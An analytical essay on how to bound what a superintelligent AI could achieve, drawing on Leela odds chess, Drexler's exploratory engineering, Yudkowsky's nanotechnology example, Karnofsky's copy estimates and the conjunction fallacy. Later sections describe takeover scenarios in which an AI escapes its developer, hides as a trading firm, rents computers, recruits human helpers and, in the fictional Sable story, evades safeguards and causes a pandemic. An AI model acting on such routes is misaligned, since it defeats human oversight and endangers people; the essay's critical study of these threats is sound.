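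Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two fast matches that show the effect of specialising the network. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat the ordinary network 7–3 at knight odds. In December, the specialised network beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, 9.5–4.5.

Even the world's best players now lose fast games at these handicaps. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 at knight odds in January 2025, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds. Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook, but he lost that match too, 9.5–4.5. He drew a match at queen odds, in even faster games.

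Ordinary players have also produced a lot of data. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) downloaded games played by Leela, the Lichess bot that offers the widest range of handicaps, from playing without two knights to playing without a queen and both rooks. For each handicap, he grouped the games by time limit and the human's rating, then calculated how often the humans won. In his own games, Leela overcame its disadvantage more often than not, and he blundered so often that he felt as if he were playing tired.

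Gillen thinks the data make Leela look stronger than it is, since he wins slightly more often than expected for his rating. He suggests that people who keep winning get bored and leave, while those who keep losing stay. Leela's fast play may also tempt players to hurry. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. Some groups contain few games, and one user who played more than a thousand distorted the result for a rating band. The win rates therefore show roughly how people do against Leela, but not how well they could do if they tried their hardest.

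### Why it can hurt to expect perfect play

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply. This works very well in an even game against another engine. When Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so this method does little to identify the move most likely to trouble a human opponent.

Suppose an engine that is losing can either exchange pieces or set a trap. If it exchanges pieces, it has a 5 per cent chance of saving the game whatever its opponent does. If it sets the trap and the opponent finds the one correct reply, its chance falls to 1 per cent. After any other reply, its chance is 60 per cent. An engine that expects the best reply compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent and exchanges pieces. But if the opponent finds the correct reply with probability p, the trap gives the engine a chance of

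p × 1% + (1 − p) × 60%.

The trap has a more than 5 per cent chance of saving the game unless the opponent finds the reply at least 93 per cent of the time. If the opponent finds it 70 per cent of the time, the chance is 18.7 per cent, nearly four times that of the exchange.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, compares Leela's strategy to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but will win only a third of the rounds against someone who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would win every round, but the opponent might notice and switch to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk when it retreats a knight to avoid an exchange or chooses a pawn formation that few people have studied. Another engine would punish these moves, but people often don't. Sadler, a grandmaster who studies computer chess, adds that an engine giving odds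 may have to sacrifice further pawns to create winning chances.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested how much an engine's assumption about its opponent matters. An engine like Leela explores possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. When it considers its opponent's turn, it increasingly concentrates on the replies that hurt it most. The longer it searches, the stronger the opponent it assumes, so it rejects traps that a person would fall into.

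Joshi's method interrupts this process. After a brief look at the opponent's options, the engine records how often it has considered each reply and keeps those proportions fixed, even if it later finds that one of the replies is a blunder. It keeps improving its own moves as usual. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
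|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search improved between 100 and 800 positions per move, but did worse at 20,000 than at 800 because it prepared for moves its actual opponent wouldn't make. Joshi's method improved at every step. The test used only one opponent, but Joshi also credits the method with a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

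Ordinary networks also struggled with unfamiliar positions. They learn from games that start with all the pieces, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* describes them playing as if missing bishops were still on the board and neglecting the weaknesses this left among their pawns. The specialised network had practised both with missing pieces and against humanlike opponents, so its success doesn't show how much each kind of practice contributed.

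### What the first experiment measured

The amateur's games against Stockfish set only a lower bound on how well a chess engine could play at each handicap, because another engine might play the same positions better. Some readers raised this objection at the time, noting that Stockfish had no practice at queen odds and did not try to exploit weaker players.

Leela soon raised the lower bound. An early version was rated 1800 at queen odds. The amateur's rapid rating on Lichess was 1600, so by the Elo formula he would score about 24 per cent of the points against it, whereas he had won about 90 per cent of his games against Stockfish with the same extra queen. By March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a person needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2550 to break even with Leela at queen odds, in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move. The amateur's blitz rating was 1200, so by the same formula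 he would score about one point in 2,400 games. That figure is very rough because the formula is unreliable across a gap that large, and he might do better with more time. But his success against Stockfish clearly does not show that an extra queen is enough for an amateur to beat every engine.

Kaufman recalls that ten years earlier, engines and typical grandmasters were about even in blitz at knight odds. A prediction of an even match at queen odds would have sounded like a joke. A later version of the bot won three of four three-minute games at queen odds against Jaan Ehlvest, a 63-year-old grandmaster who had once ranked fifth in the world. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that another new network, introduced in December 2025, gained about 50 more points in tests against other bots.

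Nobody knows how much further this can go. Gillen expects a moderate improvement, perhaps from giving Leela more computing power or teaching it the weaknesses of individual players. The amateur was right that a large enough handicap defeats any player, since a lone king can never give checkmate, but his experiment could not show how large the handicap had to be.

### What strong players can do with enough time

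Leela does much worse when its opponents have longer to think. In January 2025, it played eight games at knight odds against Joel Benjamin, a former US champion. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela replied almost instantly. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by reaching blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, a type of position that chess engines have long handled poorly.

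An event in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested rook odds at an even slower pace, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Most players sat at real boards in a chess club, with prize money to encourage serious play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, so Leela's results corresponded to a rating of about 2321. Many of the opponents were teenagers or in their early twenties and may have been underrated, in which case Leela's true level was higher.

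An extra rook did not make Leela easy to beat. Every player who beat it scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy on Lichess, which compares each player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Some players lost with scores above 90 per cent. Leela kept the positions complicated until they made a serious mistake, and usually won after they made a series of smaller ones.

At the same handicap, Leela's results in blitz against top grandmasters corresponded to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The extra time therefore helped the humans a great deal. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be about even with a player rated 2400 at rook odds, or 2600 at knight odds. In an October 2025 post quoted by Ajedrecista (2025), Uri Blass, who helped organise the Jerusalem event, wrote that Leela would still lose slow games to the best players at knight odds. He added that Kaufman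 and others on the Leela team expected it eventually to beat them even at rook odds.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game match against Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86 per cent in the first 300 games, most of them with no more than three minutes per player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with an overall score of 20–14. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and said his earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped.

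Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that such fast games prove little because people make careless errors in them. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said it was hard to persuade titled players to play such games for small prizes. The objection is fair if the question is whether Leela can beat a careful expert, but it matters less for a conflict in which people would have to respond quickly, since thinking time is one of their resources.

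### From the chessboard to the world

The amateur thought that people might defeat a much more intelligent AI if they discovered its plans early. It would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and its intelligence would be hard to use against a missile heading for its servers. But he warned that people can learn very little from his games about what advantage in such a war would be equivalent to an extra queen. Generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered, so having 30 per cent more people would not be enough.

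Humanity's starting advantage could be much larger than that, and reducing the AI's options could help people as exchanging pieces helped the amateur. A beginner who commented on Gillen's data had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life. He beat Leela on about his ninth attempt when it started without its knights and bishops. He thought that with so few pieces, Leela had too few moves to use its skill, and that he could check that he was safe against each one. People might similarly limit a dangerous system by cutting it off from the internet or, if they knew which machines it could control, by shutting those down.

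Unlike a chess player, an AI might be able to hide its resources and act for months before anyone realises there is a conflict. It could also gain material in ways that chess doesn't allow. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so a player who starts with fewer pieces can end up with more. An AI could similarly earn money, rent computers or persuade people to work for it, and it might invent technology that people had no defence against. Humanity is also not a single player, and some people might change sides.

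These possibilities make it easier for a more intelligent side to overcome a material disadvantage, but they don't show that it could overcome every disadvantage. It would have to acquire the resources before people stopped it. Leela's success also depends on a good model of human mistakes, and its developers had a million games to study by the end of 2025. An AI planning a takeover might have little chance to practise, since a failed attempt would warn people. Its opponents might also have help from other AI systems, whereas Kaufman would have refused the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess engine. Whether this help would be enough depends on how capable those systems were and whether people could trust them.

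Odds chess fixes the handicap before the first move, but people can change an AI system's resources while they use it. Gillen sees odds chess as a small-scale version of AI control, the attempt to get useful work from AI systems while restricting and monitoring them in case they are hostile. He mostly agrees with supporters of this approach about how likely AI systems of roughly human ability are to escape, but he expects that when such a system fails to solve a problem, its developers will make it cleverer and give it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape. Anyone who forecasts that a superintelligence would defeat humanity should therefore state what resources it would have when the conflict began, including any that people had given it.

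## How does one example show the least a superintelligence could do?

To support a lower bound, an analyst needs a strategy that works. Playing some games can test a chess handicap, but when a strategy relies on a machine that doesn't exist yet, the analyst can't test it and has to argue from a design and some calculations.

The engineer Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering, which means showing by design and calculation that a device we can't yet build is physically possible. His main subject is nanotechnology, meaning molecular machinery that can build products with atomic precision. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide audience. McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*, recounts that Drexler was careful to present his work as engineering of this kind, not scientific research.

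According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, exploratory engineers do early design work similar to that of ordinary engineers, but to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce rather than to manufacture a product. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, Drexler compares a universal physical theory to a statement about all possible physical systems. An exploratory engineer claims only that at least one possible device would do a certain job, so one sound design is enough to support the claim.

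### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Drexler's model for this work is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who studied space travel before the first aeroplane flew. According to a review of Drexler's ideas at Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although he did not know how to build its engines, fuel tanks or guidance system.

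The central calculation fits on one line. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, and the rocket's mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns its propellant, its speed increases by

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁).

In modern figures, a rocket needs about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach a low orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes, so propellant makes up 88 per cent of its mass at launch. The engines, tanks and cargo must make up the other 12 per cent.

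An engineer in 1903 could not have known exactly how heavy the engines and tanks would be. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer a two-stage rocket, which drops its first set of engines and tanks halfway. The table compares the cargo a 100-tonne rocket could carry if the engines and tanks made up 10 or 15 per cent of the mass at the start of each stage.

| Share taken by engines and tanks | Cargo with one stage | Cargo with two equal stages |
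|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 tonnes | 5.9 tonnes |
| 15% | Cannot reach orbit | 3.7 tonnes |

The two-stage design still works if the engineer's weight estimate is wrong by half. Exploratory engineers need wide safety margins like this because they can't build a prototype and correct their mistakes. They also avoid relying on unestablished physics. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler's account of the rocket case, in which engineers understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, but lacked the skills to make them.

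A wide margin for error may put the lower bound far below what is really possible, but Drexler's designs would be a large improvement even with such a margin. In Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, he describes "conservative" designs for computers with about 100 atoms per device, when the chips of the time used about 100 billion. If he were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the improvement would still be a millionfold.

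But a margin only protects against errors in the quantities the designer has thought of. It doesn't help if the design leaves out an important effect, or if nobody can find a way to make the parts. Tsiolkovsky's successors could start from ordinary metalworking and improve it. Drexler needed a different starting point, and he cited the molecular machinery in living cells as evidence that people could engineer complex molecular machines (Drexler, 1981).

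### Why the method gives no dates

The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation. He could not have predicted from the rocket equation how long it would take, since that depended on governments, wars and money. Drexler describes exploratory engineering as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", and distinguishes it from the study of what people will do.

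The economist Robin Hanson quotes this description in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He admires Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and agrees that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond today's. But he complains that Drexler went on to write as if full nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, and perhaps soon, without arguing that it would. The same physics would also allow technology to grow at its present rate for another few centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia.

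Hanson guessed that engineers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, his figures give 63 to 243 more years. A reader replied that the estimate was reasonable if humans did all the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could make progress much faster. That may be true, but it is a claim about AI that doesn't follow from Drexler's calculations.

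### Yudkowsky's lower-bound model

Yudkowsky relies on this kind of analysis in his 2022 list at MIRI. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with a moderately good channel for influencing the world could, without much difficulty, gain overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. In his "lower-bound model" of how this could happen, a system with internet access obtains advanced nanotechnology through ordinary commercial channels, helped by a person who doesn't know that an AI is involved, and uses it to kill everyone. He chose nanotechnology because people had already analysed its minimum capabilities in some detail, and he thought these were enough for his argument.

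The example depends on assumptions about physics, the system's design ability and its access to the world, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

The physical assumption is that machines with the required abilities are possible and can be built using a cruder technology. Exploratory engineering is directly relevant to this assumption. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler maintains that his proposal rests on well-established physical principles. He says he never proposed manipulating individual atoms, only positioning reactive molecules mechanically to guide their reactions.

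Even if a machine is physically possible, a system still has to be able to design it. Yudkowsky's system must do so with few failures, although experts disagree about whether anyone can develop a new technology without much trial and error. He accepts that nobody could run a million failed attempts at nanotechnology just to train a system. To succeed, an AI would have to apply what it had learned on other problems to one it had never practised.

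The system also needs access, which means it must be able to pay or persuade people, avoid suspicion and keep operating until it has finished. This depends more on how carefully companies check their customers and how closely developers watch their systems than on physics. People can change both practices, so a law or a monitoring system could make the example fail next year even if the physics and the design were sound.

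Suppose an analyst gives the physical assumption a 70 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, she gives the system a 60 per cent chance of being able to produce the design, and if it can, an 80 per cent chance of having the access it needs. Her confidence that the example works is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. Other examples might also support Yudkowsky's general claim, but she can't call this one a firm lower bound while she thinks it will probably fail.

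### What AlphaFold showed

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Yudkowsky recalls that when he first used his nanotechnology example, critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict these shapes without planet-sized supercomputers. He says people raise this objection less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins with nearly the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

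His point is fair, because the critics proposed an upper bound on what any intelligence could do with a realistic amount of computing power, and a system much less capable than a superintelligence exceeded it. They had apparently inferred that every method of calculation would be far too slow because the obvious one was.

AlphaFold gives less support to the rest of the example. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over several decades. No similar collection exists for the advanced machines in Yudkowsky's example, because nobody has built such machines. Predicting a protein's shape is also different from designing a protein to do a job. Neither shows that proteins could build machinery out of stronger materials.

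Drexler's 1981 paper helps Yudkowsky's case. Drexler argued that designing a protein that folds in a chosen way should be much easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because designers can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict, while biologists have to deal with whatever evolution produced. If Drexler was right, the system might not have needed to solve the problem the critics were asking about.

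The analyst from the earlier calculation might reasonably raise her estimate of the system's design ability after AlphaFold. If she raised it from 60 to 75 per cent, her confidence in the whole example would rise from 34 to 42 per cent. She would have no reason to change her estimate for access, since AlphaFold didn't have to deceive or pay anyone.

### What happened when researchers tried

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist who writes under that name, found that Yudkowsky appeared to have coined the term "diamondoid bacteria" for the machines in his example. But researchers had studied how to assemble diamond-like structures by mechanically positioning molecules. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle helped to start the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to complete the main research by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories working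 by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all of its publications were theoretical.

In one of those papers, researchers simulated a tool designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand away. The atoms bonded easily to the surface, but they tended to come away with the tool when it pulled back, because that took less energy than leaving them behind. The better of two versions of the tool failed four times out of five. The simulations also showed that two such tools would stick together if they met. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation left the atoms in place every time, which titotal found hard to believe. A commenter suggested that the earlier calculation had neglected the energy of vibrations.

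Only one experimental group joined the collaboration. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the proposals in a 2004 debate but thought them worth testing. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. The microscope's tip was hard to repair after it lost its shape, and good diamond surfaces took a lot of work to prepare. The team then moved to silicon, where they operated a tiny switch by mechanical force. Moriarty added that in the 33 years since researchers first moved single atoms with a microscope tip, nobody had used one to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

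This history is good evidence that calculations about a finished device can leave out the difficulties of making it. The tool designers had worked out how to place atoms on a surface that experimenters could barely see. The history is weaker evidence about what is possible, because only one group worked on one material for ten months. titotal acknowledges that a vast number of other materials remain, and that it is hard to prove a technology won't work unless it breaks the laws of physics.

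titotal guessed that, at the existing rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been wrong. titotal quotes a 1999 text in which Yudkowsky reported Drexler's rough estimate of 2015 and gave his own guess of no later than 2010. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* also complains that Drexler's persuasive arguments about the future have often been badly wrong. titotal's guess is of little use for predicting when nanofactories would arrive if AI did most of the research.

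titotal did consider that possibility, but expected experiments to remain slow even with a very capable AI, because someone would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Accurate simulations could take days or weeks on a supercomputer. titotal concluded that trying to build nanomachines would be a poor plan for an enemy of humanity, and that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it.

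### Does a failed example weaken the general claim?

LessWrong readers had different ideas of what titotal was disputing in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. One thought the review missed the point because it mostly assessed what human researchers could do in the near future, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence. titotal answered that the review covered only one proposed method and wasn't presented as a refutation of AI risk as a whole. Another reader asked what could count as evidence that an AI couldn't do something, if the physical difficulties of doing it didn't.

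A person who answers every difficulty by saying that a superintelligence would find a way is no longer using the example as evidence. One reader thought weeks of simulation would be no obstacle to a patient AI. This is a better reply because it addresses the actual difficulty. Someone else noted that two or perhaps three private companies were still pursuing the technology, which titotal had called fairly dead.

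Other readers argued over a story about a ship. Alice says repeatedly that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on boilers, shows that they won't. Alice then says that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter who told the story thought that Alice might still be right, but that her listeners should trust her prediction a little less. Another replied that Alice really expected a brilliant saboteur to sink the ship, and had mentioned the boilers only because people kept asking how he could do it.

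Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the saboteur is very capable, and that each method Alice proposes has a 60 per cent chance of working if he is and a 40 per cent chance if he isn't. If one method fails, the chance that he is very capable falls to 40 per cent. If ten fail, and each failure is independent evidence, it falls to less than 2 per cent. A listener who began at 95 per cent, perhaps because of the saboteur's record, would be at 93 per cent after one failure and 25 per cent after ten.

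A failed example should usually lower confidence in the general claim, by an amount that depends on the other evidence for that claim. The failure counts for more if the example was the best its supporters could find than if they chose it because it was vivid or easy to explain.

### The next feasible example

The lower bound falls to what the best remaining strategy can achieve. The claim that a superintelligence would surely think of something better is a separate premise that needs its own support.

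The LessWrong essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that biology uses only part of the range of possible designs, so a proof that nothing much better exists would have to rule out an enormous number of alternatives. This is a reasonable argument against confident upper bounds, but it doesn't establish that a better design exists for any particular purpose, or that a system could find one in time. A very large set of designs can still contain none that work, just as no arrangement of gears makes a perpetual motion machine.

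The essay's list of fallbacks is more useful. If Drexler's machines are impossible, engineered organisms might still be able to build large machines. If that is impossible too, robotic factories could make copies of themselves from raw materials. The essay cites Carl Feynman's estimate that such factories could double in number every five weeks. At that rate, one factory would become more than a thousand within a year.

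A commenter was much less optimistic, guessing that a machine shop would take about five years to reproduce everything in it except electronics and other parts it couldn't realistically make. At that rate, one shop would become only four in ten years, even if someone supplied the missing parts. The two estimates concern different systems, but they show that people who agree self-copying factories are possible can still disagree about their speed by a factor of about 50.

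Falling back on robotic factories also changes what the example shows. Nanotechnology could supposedly be both fast and secret, but robotic factories need mines, buildings, roads and a lot of electricity, so people would notice them. Another commenter expected an AI that depended on such factories to persuade investors and governments to pay for them, and to behave very well until the factories could run without humans. The AI could still become independent of humanity, but people would have years to become suspicious.

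Any replacement for Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example must also support his general claim, which is about an AI becoming independent of human infrastructure. A way of causing terrible harm is not enough. Yudkowsky has pointed out that an AI would destroy itself if it killed the people who maintained its computers before it had its own industry.

An example that sets a lower bound for a mature superintelligence may not set one for the first system to surpass the best humans, so the analyst should say which system she means. A commenter on the essay suggested that the first superintelligent systems, running on the computers available at the time, might not be clever enough to design nanotechnology or advanced biological machines. They would first need many more computers, which could take years to build.

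### Karnofsky's human-level systems

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for a similar conclusion without assuming nanotechnology or even superintelligence. He assumes that AI systems can do roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. He asks what would happen if a very large number of them cooperated to overthrow humanity, setting aside whether they would want to.

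His estimate of their number starts from the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy. A developer who has just finished training a system could use the same amount of computation to run a great many copies. If training takes C operations and a running copy uses R operations per second, the developer can run

N = C / (R × 31.6 million)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. He uses 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy. The result is about 300 million copies. He compares this with a world working-age population of about five billion, and notes that it is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

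A copy can also work around the clock, so in a year it would work more than four times as many hours as a person who works 2,000. If training had taken 100 days, the developer could run about 1.2 billion copies at once on the same machines.

The amount of computation required is at least plausible by the standards of today's language models. These use roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word or part of a word they produce. A model with 500 billion active parameters that produced 100 words or parts of words per second would use 10¹⁴ operations per second. This calculation doesn't show whether such a model could match a skilled remote worker.

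The training figure is much larger than anything developers needed when Karnofsky wrote. Outside estimates for training GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of his figure. Later models have used more, but their developers rarely publish the amount. If human-level AI needed less training than he assumed, it could arrive sooner, but its developer could run fewer copies with the computation used to train it.

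| Operations used in training | Copies at 10¹³ per second | Copies at 10¹⁴ per second | Copies at 10¹⁵ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 320,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁸ | 32 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

The range is too wide to treat 300 million as a firm minimum. With 10²⁶ operations and Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy, there would be about as many copies as a large company has employees, too few to plausibly defeat the world by numbers alone. He calls his estimate only a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation. But at the low end of the table, the argument depends almost entirely on the number of copies growing in these ways.

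Karnofsky expects people to object that humans could switch off the computers. He replies that the systems could conceal their actions, recruit human allies and acquire property where they could operate safely. He also expects businesses to use AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps including robots and weapons, so the systems might not need to seize much. AI systems held by many governments and companies would protect people only if some of them stayed on the human side, and he assumes that they would cooperate with each other against humans.

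### Why weaker assumptions persuade more people

If a machine can far surpass the best human scientists, it can also equal them, so the second claim is at least as likely as the first. Many people accept only the second, so an argument that assumes no more than that can persuade more people. It is also easier to check, because most readers have some idea of what a large number of skilled people can accomplish, while few can judge a simulation of carbon atoms. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

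In one respect, however, Karnofsky assumes more than Yudkowsky. He needs a huge number of systems that agree on a goal and act together, whereas Yudkowsky's example needs only one system with modest access to the outside world. A reader could accept that one superintelligence might design a devastating technology and still doubt that millions of AI systems, run by rival companies, would all take the same side. The two arguments therefore persuade partly different people, and refuting one does not refute the other.

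A lower bound for human-level systems also applies to a superintelligence if it has as much computation and doesn't cost much more to run. It could do whatever the human-level copies could, and perhaps something better. This argument doesn't reproduce everything in Yudkowsky's example. Karnofsky thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but he doubts that people could rely on them, because people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win.

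He also considers a world where people deliberately limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. The numbers in the table would then start very low, but anyone able to rent a lot of computing power could raise them. A single escaped system might make a few copies of itself, find human partners and earn enough to rent more machines, all while looking like an ordinary trading firm. Its early progress would depend mainly on how good computer security was and whether anyone checked who was renting the machines.

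## What is a detailed scenario good for if it will almost surely not happen?

A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of how events could go. Karnofsky's escaped system, which rents computers while looking like an ordinary trading firm, is partly one already. A writer could complete it by specifying which company built the system, what month it escaped and whom it fooled. Each added detail would make the story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

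Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going as written if all the earlier ones have. The probability of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that their own story has this problem. Each of their choices may seem plausible by itself, but a few together make the whole story very unlikely.

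A scenario's ending can be much more likely than the full sequence of steps leading to it. If the ending needs only two of the ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, and the other eight could go differently without affecting it, its probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. A critic who multiplies all ten probabilities has calculated the chance of the full sequence, not of the ending.

Although each added detail makes a scenario less likely, an adversary that needs only one plan to work can raise its chance of success by having several. If it has ten independent plans, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. But suppose every plan works if nobody checks who is renting computers and fails if somebody does. Then the chance that at least one works is still 10 per cent, no matter how many plans there are.

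Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the shared fact holds with probability q, and each of n plans then has an independent chance r of working, the probability that at least one works is

q × (1 − (1 − r)^n).

Each plan in this table has a 10 per cent chance overall.

| Chance that the shared fact holds | Chance of each plan if it holds | Chance that at least one of ten works |
|---|---|---|
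| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

If every plan depends on the same fact, adding more plans can't raise the chance that at least one works above the chance that the fact is true. So two people can agree that a superintelligence would have many options and still disagree about its chance of success, because they disagree about how much those options depend on the same facts.

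The 65 per cent figure also depends on the adversary being able to keep trying. If each failure brings a 50 per cent chance that people notice and stop it for good, the figure falls to 18 per cent. An adversary that can test its plans in secret would do better than that.

### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

Two events together can't be more probable than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how often people break this rule, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second description fits her better, and 85 per cent of the students chose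 it, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Training in statistics helped a little. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake on a version of the question that asked them to rate each statement. Knowledge of the subject did not seem to help. When doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have, they put a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone 91 per cent of the time.

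Experiments on forecasting are closer to the case of AI scenarios. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. This was more than three times as high, even though a suspension with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Psychologists dispute how much of the Linda result comes from the way people interpret the question. Interpretation is a poor explanation of the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements and had no reason to read "suspension"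 as "suspension without an invasion".

People seem to mistakenly judge two events together more probable than one of them alone mainly when one is a plausible cause of the other. When students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58 per cent thought the second more probable. When the man over 55 was unrelated to Mr F., only 29 per cent made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people given a cause and an effect tend to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the pair. A well-written AI scenario consists almost entirely of such pairs, because the writer gives each event a cause.

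Yudkowsky has long known about this. In an early post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he described the Istanbul experiment and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist added to a prediction.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could still stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, which is what a lower bound on capability requires. Scenarios can also set a lower limit on a probability. Someone who gives a particular takeover story a 2 per cent chance can't consistently give takeover less than 2 per cent, and ten mutually exclusive stories, each with a 2 per cent chance, would raise that minimum to 20 per cent.

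They warned against using a scenario as the main way to estimate a probability. They added that people tend to judge a plan more likely to succeed than to fail, even when the two are equally probable. Success is easy to tell as a story because it is one chain of likely steps, whereas failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, and none makes a good story on its own.

### Sable and AI 2027

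Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The company runs Sable on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to solve hard mathematics problems. During the run, Sable develops new ways of thinking that the company's safeguards don't recognise, and it starts planning to escape. It later gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that makes people depend on AI. Once it no longer needs people, it has no reason to keep them alive.

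Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, that they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write. They don't know when superintelligence will arrive, but they set the story in the near future because a later date would have forced them to invent more of the background. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that readers would find unbelievable in a novel.

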